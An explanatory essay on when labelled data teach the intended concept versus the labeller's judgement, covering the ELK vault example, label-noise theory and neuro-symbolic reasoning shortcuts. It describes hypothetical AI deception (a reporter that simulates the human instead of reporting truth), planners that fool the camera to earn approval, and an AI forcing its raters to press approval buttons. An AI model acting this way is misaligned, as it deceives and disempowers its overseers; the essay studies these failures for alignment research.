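# When labelled data teach a capable learner the intended concept, and when they teach the labeller's judgement

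## The intended concept, the labeller and the learner

In supervised learning, people give a computer program examples, each with an answer attached, called a label, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. People who collect labels usually have a concept in mind, such as "there is a strawberry in this picture" or "the diamond is in the room", and want the program to apply it to cases that nobody has labelled, not just reproduce the labels.

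Training uses the labels rather than the intended concept itself. A person or device produced those labels from a partial view of each case, with limited knowledge and its own habits. A capable learner can fit them in at least two ways: by applying the concept, or by predicting what the labeller would say. The two methods give different answers only where the labeller would be wrong, which is often where people would most like a machine's help.

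### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the best-known example of the problem. A building called the SmartVault holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. A person looks at predicted footage and judges whether the diamond is safe. The AI then searches for action sequences whose predicted footage the person would approve.

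A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complex, and then the person must rely almost entirely on the footage. In the footage, a plan that leaves the diamond on its pedestal looks the same as one that swaps it for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera feed.

The predictor has better information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber is about to tamper with the camera, its calculations must represent the tampering somewhere. So Christiano and colleagues add a second component, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that a person can label with confidence. For these they imagine a weak AI running the vault, whose attempts at tampering, if any, are easy to spot. The hope is that a reporter trained on the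 easy cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

### The terms

The input, x, is everything the learner can use in one case. For the reporter, x is the footage, the actions and the predictor's internal calculations. The intended concept, c*(x), is the rule that the people collecting the labels want to teach. In the vault example, it gives "yes" when the diamond is in the room and "no" when it is not. The labelling process, or labeller, is whatever produces the recorded labels, including its knowledge, habits and mistakes. It is represented by a probability, P(y | x), where y is the label it records, because it may label the same case differently on different days. In the vault example, the labeller is a person who sees the footage and the actions but not the predictor's internal calculations.

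The loss, L(f(x), y), is a number that measures how badly the answer of a predictor f misses the label; in the simplest version it is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss. Averaging the loss over the cases that arise in training, with the labels as the labeller actually produces them, gives the expected loss of f. The predictive optimum, f*, is the predictor with the lowest expected loss:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], and f* is the f for which R(f) is smallest.

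The intended concept, c*, does not appear in that line. Successful training moves a learner towards f*, and whether this also moves it towards c* depends on how f* and c* are related. A proxy is any rule other than c* that fits the labels at least as well as c* does.

The intended concept is identifiable when the data and some stated assumptions together rule out every rival that fits at least as well and differs from it where it matters. In symbols, the assumptions allow no rule f with R(f) ≤ R(c*) and f(x) ≠ c*(x) for some x that the system will meet in use. The assumptions are needed because labels alone may not rule out such rivals. For example, a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it outputs "banana", can fit a finite set of labels perfectly. Christiano and colleagues set this reporter aside because they expect ordinary training methods to avoid anything so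 contrived. That assumption is reasonable, but the labels do not establish it. The same gap exists when the data are actions instead of labels. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes an underdetermination problem for machines that learn what people value by watching them, since many different values are consistent with any given behaviour.

The notation c*(x) also assumes that x contains enough information to determine the correct label, though strictly the concept is about the room. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) makes the general point using latent variables, the things in a person's picture of the world that the person infers and does not directly observe. People care about the actual state of these things, not their own estimates of them. Someone can want a stranger to be happy without ever finding out whether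 the stranger is. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures mostly fail to show it, so the person ranks that world too high. From rankings like these, the AI may learn that the person prefers genocides that are not reported in the news. Wentworth also raises a harder problem, which the vault example mostly avoids. Some things people care about, such as the happiness of ghosts, may correspond to nothing in the world, and then it is unclear what the correct label would be.

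Christiano and colleagues chose a diamond for their vault example partly because whether a diamond is present has a clear answer. They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows that it is wrong. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the camera, the reporter has no better information to report, so its wrong answer is an ordinary mistake and doesn't count as a failure.

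### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets, so that they can say precisely what the reporter might learn. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which, together with probabilities for those dependencies. The two nets need not have the same variables. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a separate variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

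The direct translator is a reporter that answers with what the model represents as true. It finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables, checks which of the person's options matches that location, and fills in the person's net with what the person ought to believe. The human simulator is a reporter that answers with what a human labeller would conclude from what the human can see. It takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, including footage still to come, and runs the person's own reasoning on them to fill in the net with what the person would believe.

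| What happens | Is the diamond in the room? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in view of the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief doctors the camera feed undetectably | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the top two rows, both reporters match every label and have a loss of zero. The human simulator does so almost trivially, as *ELK Proposal*, a later attempt at a solution, explains, because it reproduces the process that made the labels. Nothing in the loss favours the translator. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, changes a model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two reporters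 it would find. The intended concept is therefore not identifiable from these labels unless someone adds an assumption that rules the simulator out. If the data also include a case from the bottom two rows, with its mistaken "yes", the simulator fits them better than the translator does.

One may object that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. The report replies that if a training method cannot produce an honest reporter even here, there is little reason to trust it in messier cases. This is a persuasive reason to require that proposed solutions work in the simple case. It is much weaker evidence of how often real training would produce a human simulator, which the vault, as a thought experiment, cannot measure.

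### Representing, answering and pursuing

People who ask whether an AI "has learned" a concept may mean different things. They may be asking whether the system represents the concept, so that something inside it tracks whether the diamond is in the room, whether its answers follow the concept, or whether it pursues the concept by choosing actions to keep the diamond in the room.

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, ran into exactly this ambiguity. Tyre asked whether a powerful AI that received a trillion examples of situations he would call happy (picnics, waterparks, a film with friends, with some hated camping trips as contrast) would pick up a good enough concept of happiness. Wentworth replied that the question had two readings. On one, it asks whether some of the AI's thinking is organised around a roughly human concept of happiness,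 which other processes inside the AI can refer to. He guessed that it would be, and that this takes no labels at all, since training on unlabelled data would do it. On the other reading, it asks whether a planning process inside the AI takes that concept as its target. Here he guessed not. Training rewards high ratings, so wherever ratings and happiness differ during training, an AI that pursues high ratings earns more than one that pursues happiness. (He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose claim about systematic errors in human ratings had started the conversation, would probably say no on both readings.)

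Tyre took this for the distinction between outer alignment (whether the training signal rewards what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system ends up pursuing it). Wentworth disagreed, because a training signal is outside the AI, while the concept an AI thinks with and the concept it aims at are both inside.

Answering falls between these two and is separate from both, as the vault example shows. If the reporter is a human simulator, it answers "yes, the diamond is there" even though the predictor accurately represents the theft. A reporter could also answer truthfully inside a system whose planner doesn't use its answers. Wentworth observed that Yudkowsky's claim concerns an AI that optimises hard for human ratings, which leaves a similar gap. Someone could accept the claim and still think that an AI trained on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people would provide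 more of the happy kind when asked.

A model can represent a concept more or less simply. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers a simulation of a forest that follows every molecule. The simulation contains everything there is to know about the trees, but no part of it stands for "tree". In neural networks trained to predict, however, researchers have found single neurons, or simple directions in the activity of a few neurons, that respond to trees. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" summarises whatever about one tree is relevant far away from it, which makes the concept useful to any predictor with limited computing power. His considered guess was that there is about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of such systems would represent human values equally simply. A direct translator may therefore be easy or hard to build, depending on how plainly the predictor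 represents the diamond.

The main subject here is answering, that is, which rule a trained system's answers follow and when the labels determine that rule. Representation matters because a learner cannot base its answers on something it does not represent. Pursuit matters because people may use the answers to choose actions. If the vault's planner scores its plans by asking a human simulator whether the diamond is safe, plans that fool the camera score as well as plans that stop the thief, so the scores do not steer the search away from them.

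### Where the problem comes from

Paul Christiano's 2015 essay "Two kinds of generalization" is an early discussion of whether a trained system will carry on in the way its trainers meant or in whatever way earns reward. The following March, Christiano (2016) discussed the question with Yudkowsky, using the example of an AI that has to make a safe burrito, and argued for treating separately the cases in which people simply hope that the AI will generalise the concept. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, described one person who places objects in front of a webcam and another who presses a button on seeing a strawberry. The button is supposed to point to strawberries, but a learner might take it to point to whatever makes that person think of a strawberry, or to whatever presses the button. In 2020 Wentworth described the problem of what a person's concepts refer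 to, calling it the pointers problem, a name he borrowed from another writer's posts. In *Alignment By Default* he speculated that labels of just the right quality might lead a learner to the intended concept anyway. Christiano wrote *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* in 2021, after seven years of conversations in which he found that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected some strategy to make smart models report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. He wanted the simplest case in which the optimists' hope looked hard to fulfil. That December, Christiano and colleagues published the report containing the vault example. They give much of the credit to earlier work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard Yudkowsky's strawberry as essentially their own counterexample. Yudkowsky was mostly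 concerned with mistakes in the labels, whereas they focused first on the possibility that a model of the human is simpler to learn than a translation, even when the labels contain no mistakes.

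## What unlimited labels converge to

Suppose the labeller can label an unlimited number of new cases from the same stream, the learner can represent any rule, and training minimises its expected loss. Then no error comes from a shortage of data or a weak learner, and the learner ends exactly at the predictive optimum, f*.

### The best prediction of a label

Many classifiers output a probability for each possible label. The usual way to train them is with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the label the labeller then recorded. A predictor that gave this label 98 percent pays about 0.02, and one that gave it 2 percent pays about 3.9. If q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for label y on input x, its expected log loss on that input is

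−Σ P(y | x) log q(y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x) + Σ P(y | x) log [ P(y | x) / q(y | x) ],

where each sum runs over the possible labels. The first term on the right measures how unpredictable the labeller is on this input, and no predictor can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(y | x) equals P(y | x) for every label. So on every input that occurs in training, the optimum is the true probability of each label given the input.

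That probability describes the labeller, and the diamond affects it only through what the labeller records. *Bounded Adjustment with Reliability-Guided Embedding for Imbalanced Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for its proposed training method, which identifies the probabilities of the observed labels, not of the correct ones, when the labels are corrupted.

A system that has to answer "yes" or "no" can give the more probable label, which amounts to thresholding the probability at one half. Let e(x) be the probability that the labeller gets input x wrong. With two classes, the correct label has probability 1 − e(x), so the thresholded optimum matches c*(x) when e(x) is below one half and contradicts it when e(x) is above one half. With more classes, the most probable label can be correct even when e(x) is above one half, because the errors may be split among several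 wrong labels. If a labeller names the right breed of dog 30 percent of the time and no other breed more than 10 percent of the time, the optimum names the right breed.

The condition applies to each input separately, while a labeller's overall accuracy is an average, but that average still limits how often the optimum can be wrong. A wrong label can be the most common one only on inputs where the labeller errs at least half the time, so the share of such inputs is at most twice the overall error rate. If a labeller is right 98 percent of the time, the optimum is wrong on at most 4 percent of cases, and perhaps on none.

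Whether an error counts as random also depends on the learner's input. A labeller might get most clips wrong after midnight but label few clips at that hour. If the input doesn't include the time, the daytime labels of similar clips outnumber the late ones, so the optimum follows the daytime labels. If the input includes a timestamp, the optimum also predicts the midnight mistakes, so the extra information makes it worse at the intended task.

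### A labeller who is right 98 percent of the time

An error rate of 2 percent would be good by ordinary standards. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong across ten datasets commonly used to test image, text and audio classifiers. Some of the causes it lists would produce systematic errors. Doctors have repeatedly changed the definition of sepsis, for example, so many labels in older medical datasets disagree with current guidelines.

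Suppose a labeller judges vault clips and is right on 98 percent of them. In 2 percent of the clips, the diamond is gone, but someone has put a screen in front of the camera that shows it in place. The learner's input includes the predictor's internal calculations, which give it enough information to recognise these clips. The table shows three ways the labeller's errors could be distributed across the clips.

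| Where the errors fall | Labeller's error rate on screen clips | Optimum's probability of the label "yes" on screen clips | Thresholded answer on screen clips | Labels the thresholded optimum misses | Labels the intended concept misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random over all clips | 2% | 2% | No (correct) | 2% | 2% |
| Partly on screen clips | 40% | 40% | No (correct) | 2% | 2% |
| Only on screen clips | 100% | 100% | Yes (wrong) | 0% | 2% |

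In the first two cases, thresholding the best available predictor of the labels gives the intended concept. In the third, the best available predictor is wrong on every screen clip but fits the labels better than the intended concept does.

Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. Brodley and Friedl (1999) pointed out in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* that if one mechanism labels all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set, so high accuracy may mean that a method has fitted those errors well. Here, a learner that imitated the labeller would score 100 percent on new clips labelled by the same labeller, while one that always reported the truth would score 98 percent.

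The 2 percent matters far more once the vault's planner uses the answers to choose actions. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, of which a hundred protect the diamond, 900 put a screen in front of the camera, and the rest visibly fail. If the labeller's errors were random, the thresholded optimum would approve only the hundred good plans. If the errors all fell on screen clips, it would also approve the 900 screen plans, and a planner that picked an approved plan at random would lose the diamond nine times in ten. A planner that looked for the highest probability of a "yes" could lose it even more often, because a screen can show a perfect picture, while a real diamond in poor light might make the labeller hesitate.

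### What theorems on label noise guarantee

Theorists have studied wrong labels since the 1980s, mostly under the name of label noise. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from travellers whose bags an inspector has searched. The inspector sometimes misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. In their model, each label is wrong independently with the same probability e, which is below one half.

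Angluin and Laird proved that the official can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, given a finite list of rules that includes the true one. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, a rule that differs from the truth on a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the labels at the rate e + d(1 − 2e). When 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the true rule disagrees with 40 percent of them, and a rule that is wrong about one traveller in ten disagrees with 42 percent. With enough examples, the official can detect this difference. Angluin and Laird contrast random errors with malicious ones, where an adversary picks the corrupted examples, and cite a proof by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide class of problems, no learner can then guarantee an error at or below the rate of corruption. Two percent of errors can therefore be harmless if they are random but impossible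 to overcome if an adversary chooses them.

Modern networks can reach the same kind of optimum. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers a labeller who sorts examples into K classes, errs at the same rate everywhere and picks each wrong class equally often. The probability that an example is labelled as a given class is then a constant plus a fixed multiple of the probability that it belongs to that class. If fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, the multiple is positive, so the most probable label is also the most probable true class. With ten classes, this holds for any error rate below 90 percent. The theorem covers networks whose outputs converge to the label probabilities as data accumulate, which earlier work had established for several kinds of network.

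Labellers often make one kind of mistake more than another. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that if the error rate depends only on the true class, the optimum for the recorded labels differs from the correct one only in its threshold. For example, a labeller might always recognise a safe diamond but also record "safe" for 40 percent of the missing ones. The optimum then answers "safe" whenever the true probability of safety exceeds one sixth. This does no harm where the input settles the matter, because the true probability there is 0 or 1. Where the input leaves real doubt, it makes the system reckless. Someone who knows the two error rates can repair it by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights in the loss, which in this example means answering "safe" only when the predicted probability of that label exceeds 70 percent. (Several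 labellers who judge the same cases can sometimes supply these rates.)

The error rate may also vary from one input to the next, since a blurred X-ray is harder to read than a sharp one. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that the best yes-or-no classifier stays the same if, on each input, the labeller is equally likely to err in either direction and errs less than half the time. This guarantee holds only for a threshold of one half, so it doesn't cover the cautious uses where people would most want it. An owner who wants the vault to answer "safe" only when it is at least 90 percent sure would have to set the threshold on recorded labels at 74 percent for clips the labeller gets wrong a fifth of the time and at 58 percent for those it gets wrong two fifths of the time, which requires knowing the error rate on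 each clip.

If error rates can depend on both the input and the true label, even unlimited noisy labels don't, in general, teach a learner the intended concept. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that in the worst case, every method that uses only noisy labels has an error proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it has. To remove this error, a learner needs some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

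Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, traced this leftover error to the inputs where the most probable label differs from the most probable truth. If these inputs make up a fraction ε of all cases, training that ignores the noise ends with an excess error of at most ε, and with K classes no method can guarantee less than ε(K − 1)/K. The two-class vault illustrates the gap between these bounds. A learner that knew which clips had worthless labels could guess on those and be right half the time, but it cannot work out from the labels which clips those are.

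The consistency theorems are sound, but many assume that labels always carry some information, which is not true in the guarded vault. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) has a typical condition: on every input, the chance of recording "no" when the truth is "yes", plus the chance of recording "yes" when the truth is "no", must be less than one. On a screen clip the labeller records "yes" in either case, so the two chances are 0 and 1 and the condition fails. Even when it holds, the optimum can be wrong. Chances of 5 and 90 percent satisfy the condition, yet the labeller still records "yes" for nine in ten missing diamonds.

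### Networks trained on mostly wrong labels

The best-known experiment on wrong labels, often taken as reassurance, is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). They started with correctly labelled images and added a chosen number of copies of each with random labels. They trained several kinds of network on the mixtures, without trying to clean the labels, and tested them on correctly labelled images.

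On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still reached 91 percent accuracy when trained with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, a larger network exceeded 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, a network trained with five random labels per correct one included the right class in its top five predictions more than 70 percent of the time.

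The one-half condition and its many-class version explain why this is possible. A random label for a digit is right one time in ten, so when each correct label comes with 100 random ones, about 11 of the 101 are correct and each wrong digit receives about 10. Rolnick and colleagues suggested that the random labels push the network in directions that roughly cancel, while the small surplus of correct labels keeps pushing the same way. With more random labels, the network also needed more correct ones: about 2,000 for 90 percent accuracy on MNIST when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

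They also made some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. One version favoured the digits that networks most often confuse with the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

This was a good test of whether networks can find a faint signal, but it didn't test whether they copy predictable mistakes. The wrong labels depended only on the digit's class, not on the individual image. If every seven with a crossbar had been given the label "one", the correct label would have been in the minority on those images, and a network that fitted the data well would have called them ones. Rolnick and colleagues stressed that they had studied only non-adversarial noise.

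People's mistakes in labelling photographs are fairly benign. Zhu and colleagues studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had got 40 percent of the labels wrong. By comparing a simple classifier trained on the clean labels with one trained on the human labels, they estimated that the most probable human label was wrong in at most about 4 percent of cases. A simple classifier trained on the faulty labels, using features from a network that had learned from images without labels, got 95.7 percent of the test images right. The 4 percent figure is rough, since simple classifiers can miss fine patterns in the errors. It also comes from a task in which the annotators could see everything that mattered, whereas the vault's labeller cannot see behind the screen, however carefully or often they label.

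### Systematic errors in human ratings

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre and Wentworth analyse Yudkowsky's argument about ratings, the twentieth point in a list of reasons to expect powerful AI to be deadly. The argument's first step is that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The second is that the best predictive explanation of their answers therefore includes the errors and gives high scores to the cases that fool people. The third is that if an AI perfectly learns and perfectly maximises what the ratings refer to, people die.

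The first step is an empirical claim, and its truth varies with the subject. It has little support from photographs of frogs and trucks, and more from judgements about one's own life. In one of Wentworth's examples, a visitor to a theme park spends 95 percent of the day in queues, but the queues later make up perhaps 30 percent of the memory. As Wentworth recalls the research, people also underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. A commenter added the question of how much to spend to save one child from leukaemia. Most people will say there is no limit, though no society could act on that answer.

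The second step follows from the derivation of P(y | x), except that when the system gives only its most probable answer, an error has to occur more than half the time on an input to change that answer. Ratings on a scale don't have this protection. A learner that predicts numerical ratings under squared loss does best by predicting the average rating for each input. Errors that average zero cancel, but any consistent bias, however small, shifts the prediction by the same amount.

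Yudkowsky calls this "a fact about the territory, not the map", and he is right about the optimum. P(y | x) is a property of the people who give the ratings, so a cleverer learner will only reproduce it more exactly. He needs the errors to be "compactly describable" for the separate case of limited data, where a learner can pick up a simple pattern of errors sooner than a complicated one.

Tyre doubted that real training reaches this limit. An AI trained with human feedback has to generalise to some extent. If it learned only that stabbing people with pine-handled knives is bad, it might stab someone with a birch-handled one. Tyre hoped that it would learn something like "do not violate anyone's body" and stop there, without learning a full model of how the ratings came about. That hope fails at the optimum, because the full model earns more reward, but it may hold short of the optimum, and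 Tyre said that he was still intuitively unconvinced. Yudkowsky's second step is a theorem about where training would end, and it gives much weaker evidence about where a particular system will stop.

### How much error a search can tolerate

Tyre's main objection was to the third step. A reward model is trained to predict ratings, and its output then serves as the reward for another system. Tyre accepted that such a model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose some value there, but asked why a slightly wrong model would be a catastrophe.

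Wentworth answered that an approximation is fine if it is roughly correct everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in some situations, so "a little off" misdescribes them.

A short calculation supports him. Suppose the rating r(x) of every outcome x is within C of its true value v(x). The top-rated outcome is rated at least as high as the best outcome, and each of these ratings is off by at most C, so the top-rated outcome's true value is at most 2C below that of the best. This bound holds no matter how hard the AI searches, so the loss is small if the errors are small everywhere.

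An error that is small only on average gives no such guarantee. In the vault, the ratings were right 98 percent of the time, and the search selected from the other 2 percent. The direction of the error also matters. The calculation requires only that no outcome is rated far above its value and that the best outcome is not rated far below its value. Rating a terrible outcome too low does no harm, which is one of the loopholes Wentworth mentions.

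Tyre gave an example that seemed to count against Wentworth. At twenty he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light, quick books. This looked to him like a crude measure failing in familiar territory, but it also fits Wentworth's account. Page counts may have tracked learning tolerably well across the books he used to choose. They had always badly overrated light books, but this did him little harm until he had a reason to pick them.

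A commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, objected that selecting hard on a flawed score can still yield real value. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error. If extremely high values are more common than extremely large errors, the highest scores come mostly from real value, and selecting harder keeps increasing it. Another commenter replied that the errors people worry about are not independent of value, and the first agreed that independence is a very strong assumption. It fails completely in the vault case, because the rating is too high exactly when the diamond is missing.

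How bad the result is depends on how large the worst rating errors are and whether the AI can reach the outcomes where they occur. Wentworth's everyday examples don't settle either point. He thought that mild optimisation of such ratings would lead to something like the present economy, in which many people are visibly well off but not very happy from moment to moment. His deadly cases are thought experiments, such as an AI that locks its raters into mechanical suits and forces them to press the thumbs-up button.

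Tyre pointed out that training would penalize any plan like that. Wentworth replied that in training the AI could seize only simulated people, and the real raters, still free, would give it a low score. Once the AI could reach the real raters, the same accurate model of how ratings come about would predict a high score for using the suits. More labels from training would not prevent this, because training includes no case in which the AI has captured the people who rate it.

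Tyre then asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters knew everything. Wentworth said it roughly would, since ratings and happiness would then agree throughout training. But the labels would still not determine whether the AI ended up wanting happy people or ratings that indicate happy people, and the two could differ after training.

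## Different concepts that fit every label

Even an unlimited supply of correct labels can fit more than one concept. Training on them can eliminate any rule that is wrong somewhere in the support, the set of inputs that can occur in the training data. A rule that is wrong only outside the support survives, because no label contradicts it.

### Agreement on the support

Let F be the class of candidate rules, meaning every rule the learner might end up with under the assumptions people are prepared to make. Suppose F includes the intended concept, c*. Unlimited correct labels leave only the candidates that match c* everywhere in the support, S. They identify the concept on a new input x if all the remaining candidates give the same answer there. To be sure of this before knowing which member of F is the intended concept, people need a condition on the whole class. For any two rules f and g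 in F,

if f(s) = g(s) for every s in S, then f(x) = g(x).

In words, any two candidates that agree on the support must also agree on the new input.

Suppose the candidates are all the straight lines on a graph and the support is two points. Two lines that agree at two points agree everywhere, so two correct values determine the line. If the candidates also include parabolas, infinitely many curves pass through both points, and repeating the measurements at those points eliminates none of them. A third point would help, and so would a good reason to exclude some of the parabolas. With no restriction on F, the condition fails at every input outside the support, because for each rule F contains another rule that differs from it only at that input.

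The vault's direct translator and human simulator fail the condition, since they agree on every case that a person can label correctly but disagree about convincing fakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In their running example, an AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so their feedback can depend only on what they observe. Even if that feedback is correct throughout training, a direct translator and a human simulator can both score perfectly. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine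 the agent's internals.

### Reading digits from their sums

The most detailed theory of such ties comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. In a typical system, a network detects concepts in an input, and a hand-written formula computes the final answer from them. People usually label only the final answer, because labelling every concept would cost much more.

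In a standard test, the network sees two images of handwritten digits and receives only their sum as a label. The intended concept is the digit that each image shows. Suppose that every training pair contains one even digit and one odd digit, and let h(d) be the digit that the network reads when an image shows d. To get every training sum right, it needs

h(e) + h(o) = e + o

for every even digit e and odd digit o. Rearranging gives h(e) − e = o − h(o). The left side does not involve o and the right side does not involve e, so both must equal some constant, k. The network therefore reads every even digit as k higher than it is and every odd digit as k lower. Its readings have to lie between 0 and 9. A reading of k for the digit 0 means that k cannot be negative, and a reading of 8 + k for the digit 8 means that k cannot exceed 1.

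That leaves two possible values of k. If k is 0, the network reads every digit correctly. If k is 1, it reads a 2 as a 3 and a 7 as a 6, which still add up to 9. It misreads all ten digits but still gets every training sum right. If it is shown a 2 and a 4, it reads them as 3 and 5 and answers 8 instead of 6. Its answer is always 2 too high for two even digits and 2 too low for two odd digits.

These two ways of reading the digits give the same sums on the support but different sums for pairs of the same parity, so the agreement condition fails for those pairs. They also identify digits differently in the training images, and the labels allow both readings because they record only the sums.

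### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading the concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true one. They also show how to count shortcuts. Let g be the list of true concepts in an input, such as (2, 7). Let α(g) be the list that the network reads and β the formula, which here is addition. A reading fits every label if

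β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

The number of deterministic shortcuts is the number of readings that pass this test, minus one for the correct reading. A shortcut is deterministic if the network always reads the same true list in the same way. The theorem assumes that the input contains enough information to recover the true concepts and that the formula gives each list exactly one label, so none of these shortcuts is caused by poor images or ambiguous formulas.

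The readings that fit every label are easiest to count when the training data cover every combination of concepts and nothing restricts the network. If n combinations lead to the same label, the network can read each of them as any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities for that label. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, multiply these numbers over all the labels. They apply the formula to three bits labelled by whether the number of ones is odd. Four of the eight combinations lead to each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit, and all but one are wrong. Only the correct reading fits if each label comes from a single combination, which is rare.

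The same method works for the even-and-odd digits. An odd sum always comes from one even and one odd digit, so the 50 ordered training pairs include every way of making each odd sum. The table shows how many readings of those pairs fit every sum under different assumptions about the network.

| Assumption about the network | Readings that fit every sum |
|---|---|
| It reads the two images together, without restriction | About 6 × 10³⁹ |
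| It reads them together, but never reads two different pairs the same way | About 7 × 10²⁴ |
| It reads each image separately, with one reader for the left and another for the right | 4 |
| It uses the same reader for both images | 2 |

More data of the same kind would not change any of these numbers, but one new pair of even digits would rule out the wrong reading in the last row.

Broader coverage does not always help. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a self-driving car that must stop when it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would mistake a pedestrian for a red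 light and drive on.

This overview also gives a theorem by Yang and colleagues about how wrong the learned concepts can be. Unless every label that occurs is compatible with only one list of concepts, an unrestricted network can have zero label loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss. The concept loss can grow this large because log loss has no upper limit and the network can be confident in wrong concepts that still give the right labels.

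Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found a similar gap on real driving scenes. They trained a system to choose among actions such as stopping and turning left, using 21 concepts and a fixed set of traffic rules. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. The system scored 71.4 out of 100 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. When they also trained it on concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. Some of the shortfall is ordinary error, since these scenes are hard to interpret and some of the concept labels were poor.

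### Assumptions that leave one reading

The simplest useful assumption is that the network processes each part of the input separately, using the same component each time. Marconato and colleagues tested the effect of this restriction by training three kinds of neuro-symbolic system with and without it on three-bit parity and digit addition, with every combination present in the training data. For each method and task, they collected 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of the parity models and between 83 and 100 percent of the addition models learned shortcuts without the restriction, but none of the models trained with it did.

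The parity result arises because a shared reader that swapped 0 and 1 in all three bits would turn an odd number of ones into an even number, contradicting the labels. With two bits, the swap leaves the answer unchanged. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network on pairs of handwritten 0s and 1s, labelled only by whether the two digits differed. All 20 runs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them, about the half expected by chance, read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

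A network that treats the digits as independent cannot represent uncertainty about which digit is which and still predict the labels. If it gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, it also gives an even chance that they match, so it fails at the task. Van Krieken and colleagues trained another network that assigned probabilities to whole pairs, with a loss that favoured spreading them evenly over the pairs consistent with the label. This network predicted the labels correctly, and when the digits differed, it gave probability one half to (0, 1) and one half to (1, 0). That even split is correct because the labels do not determine which digit is which.

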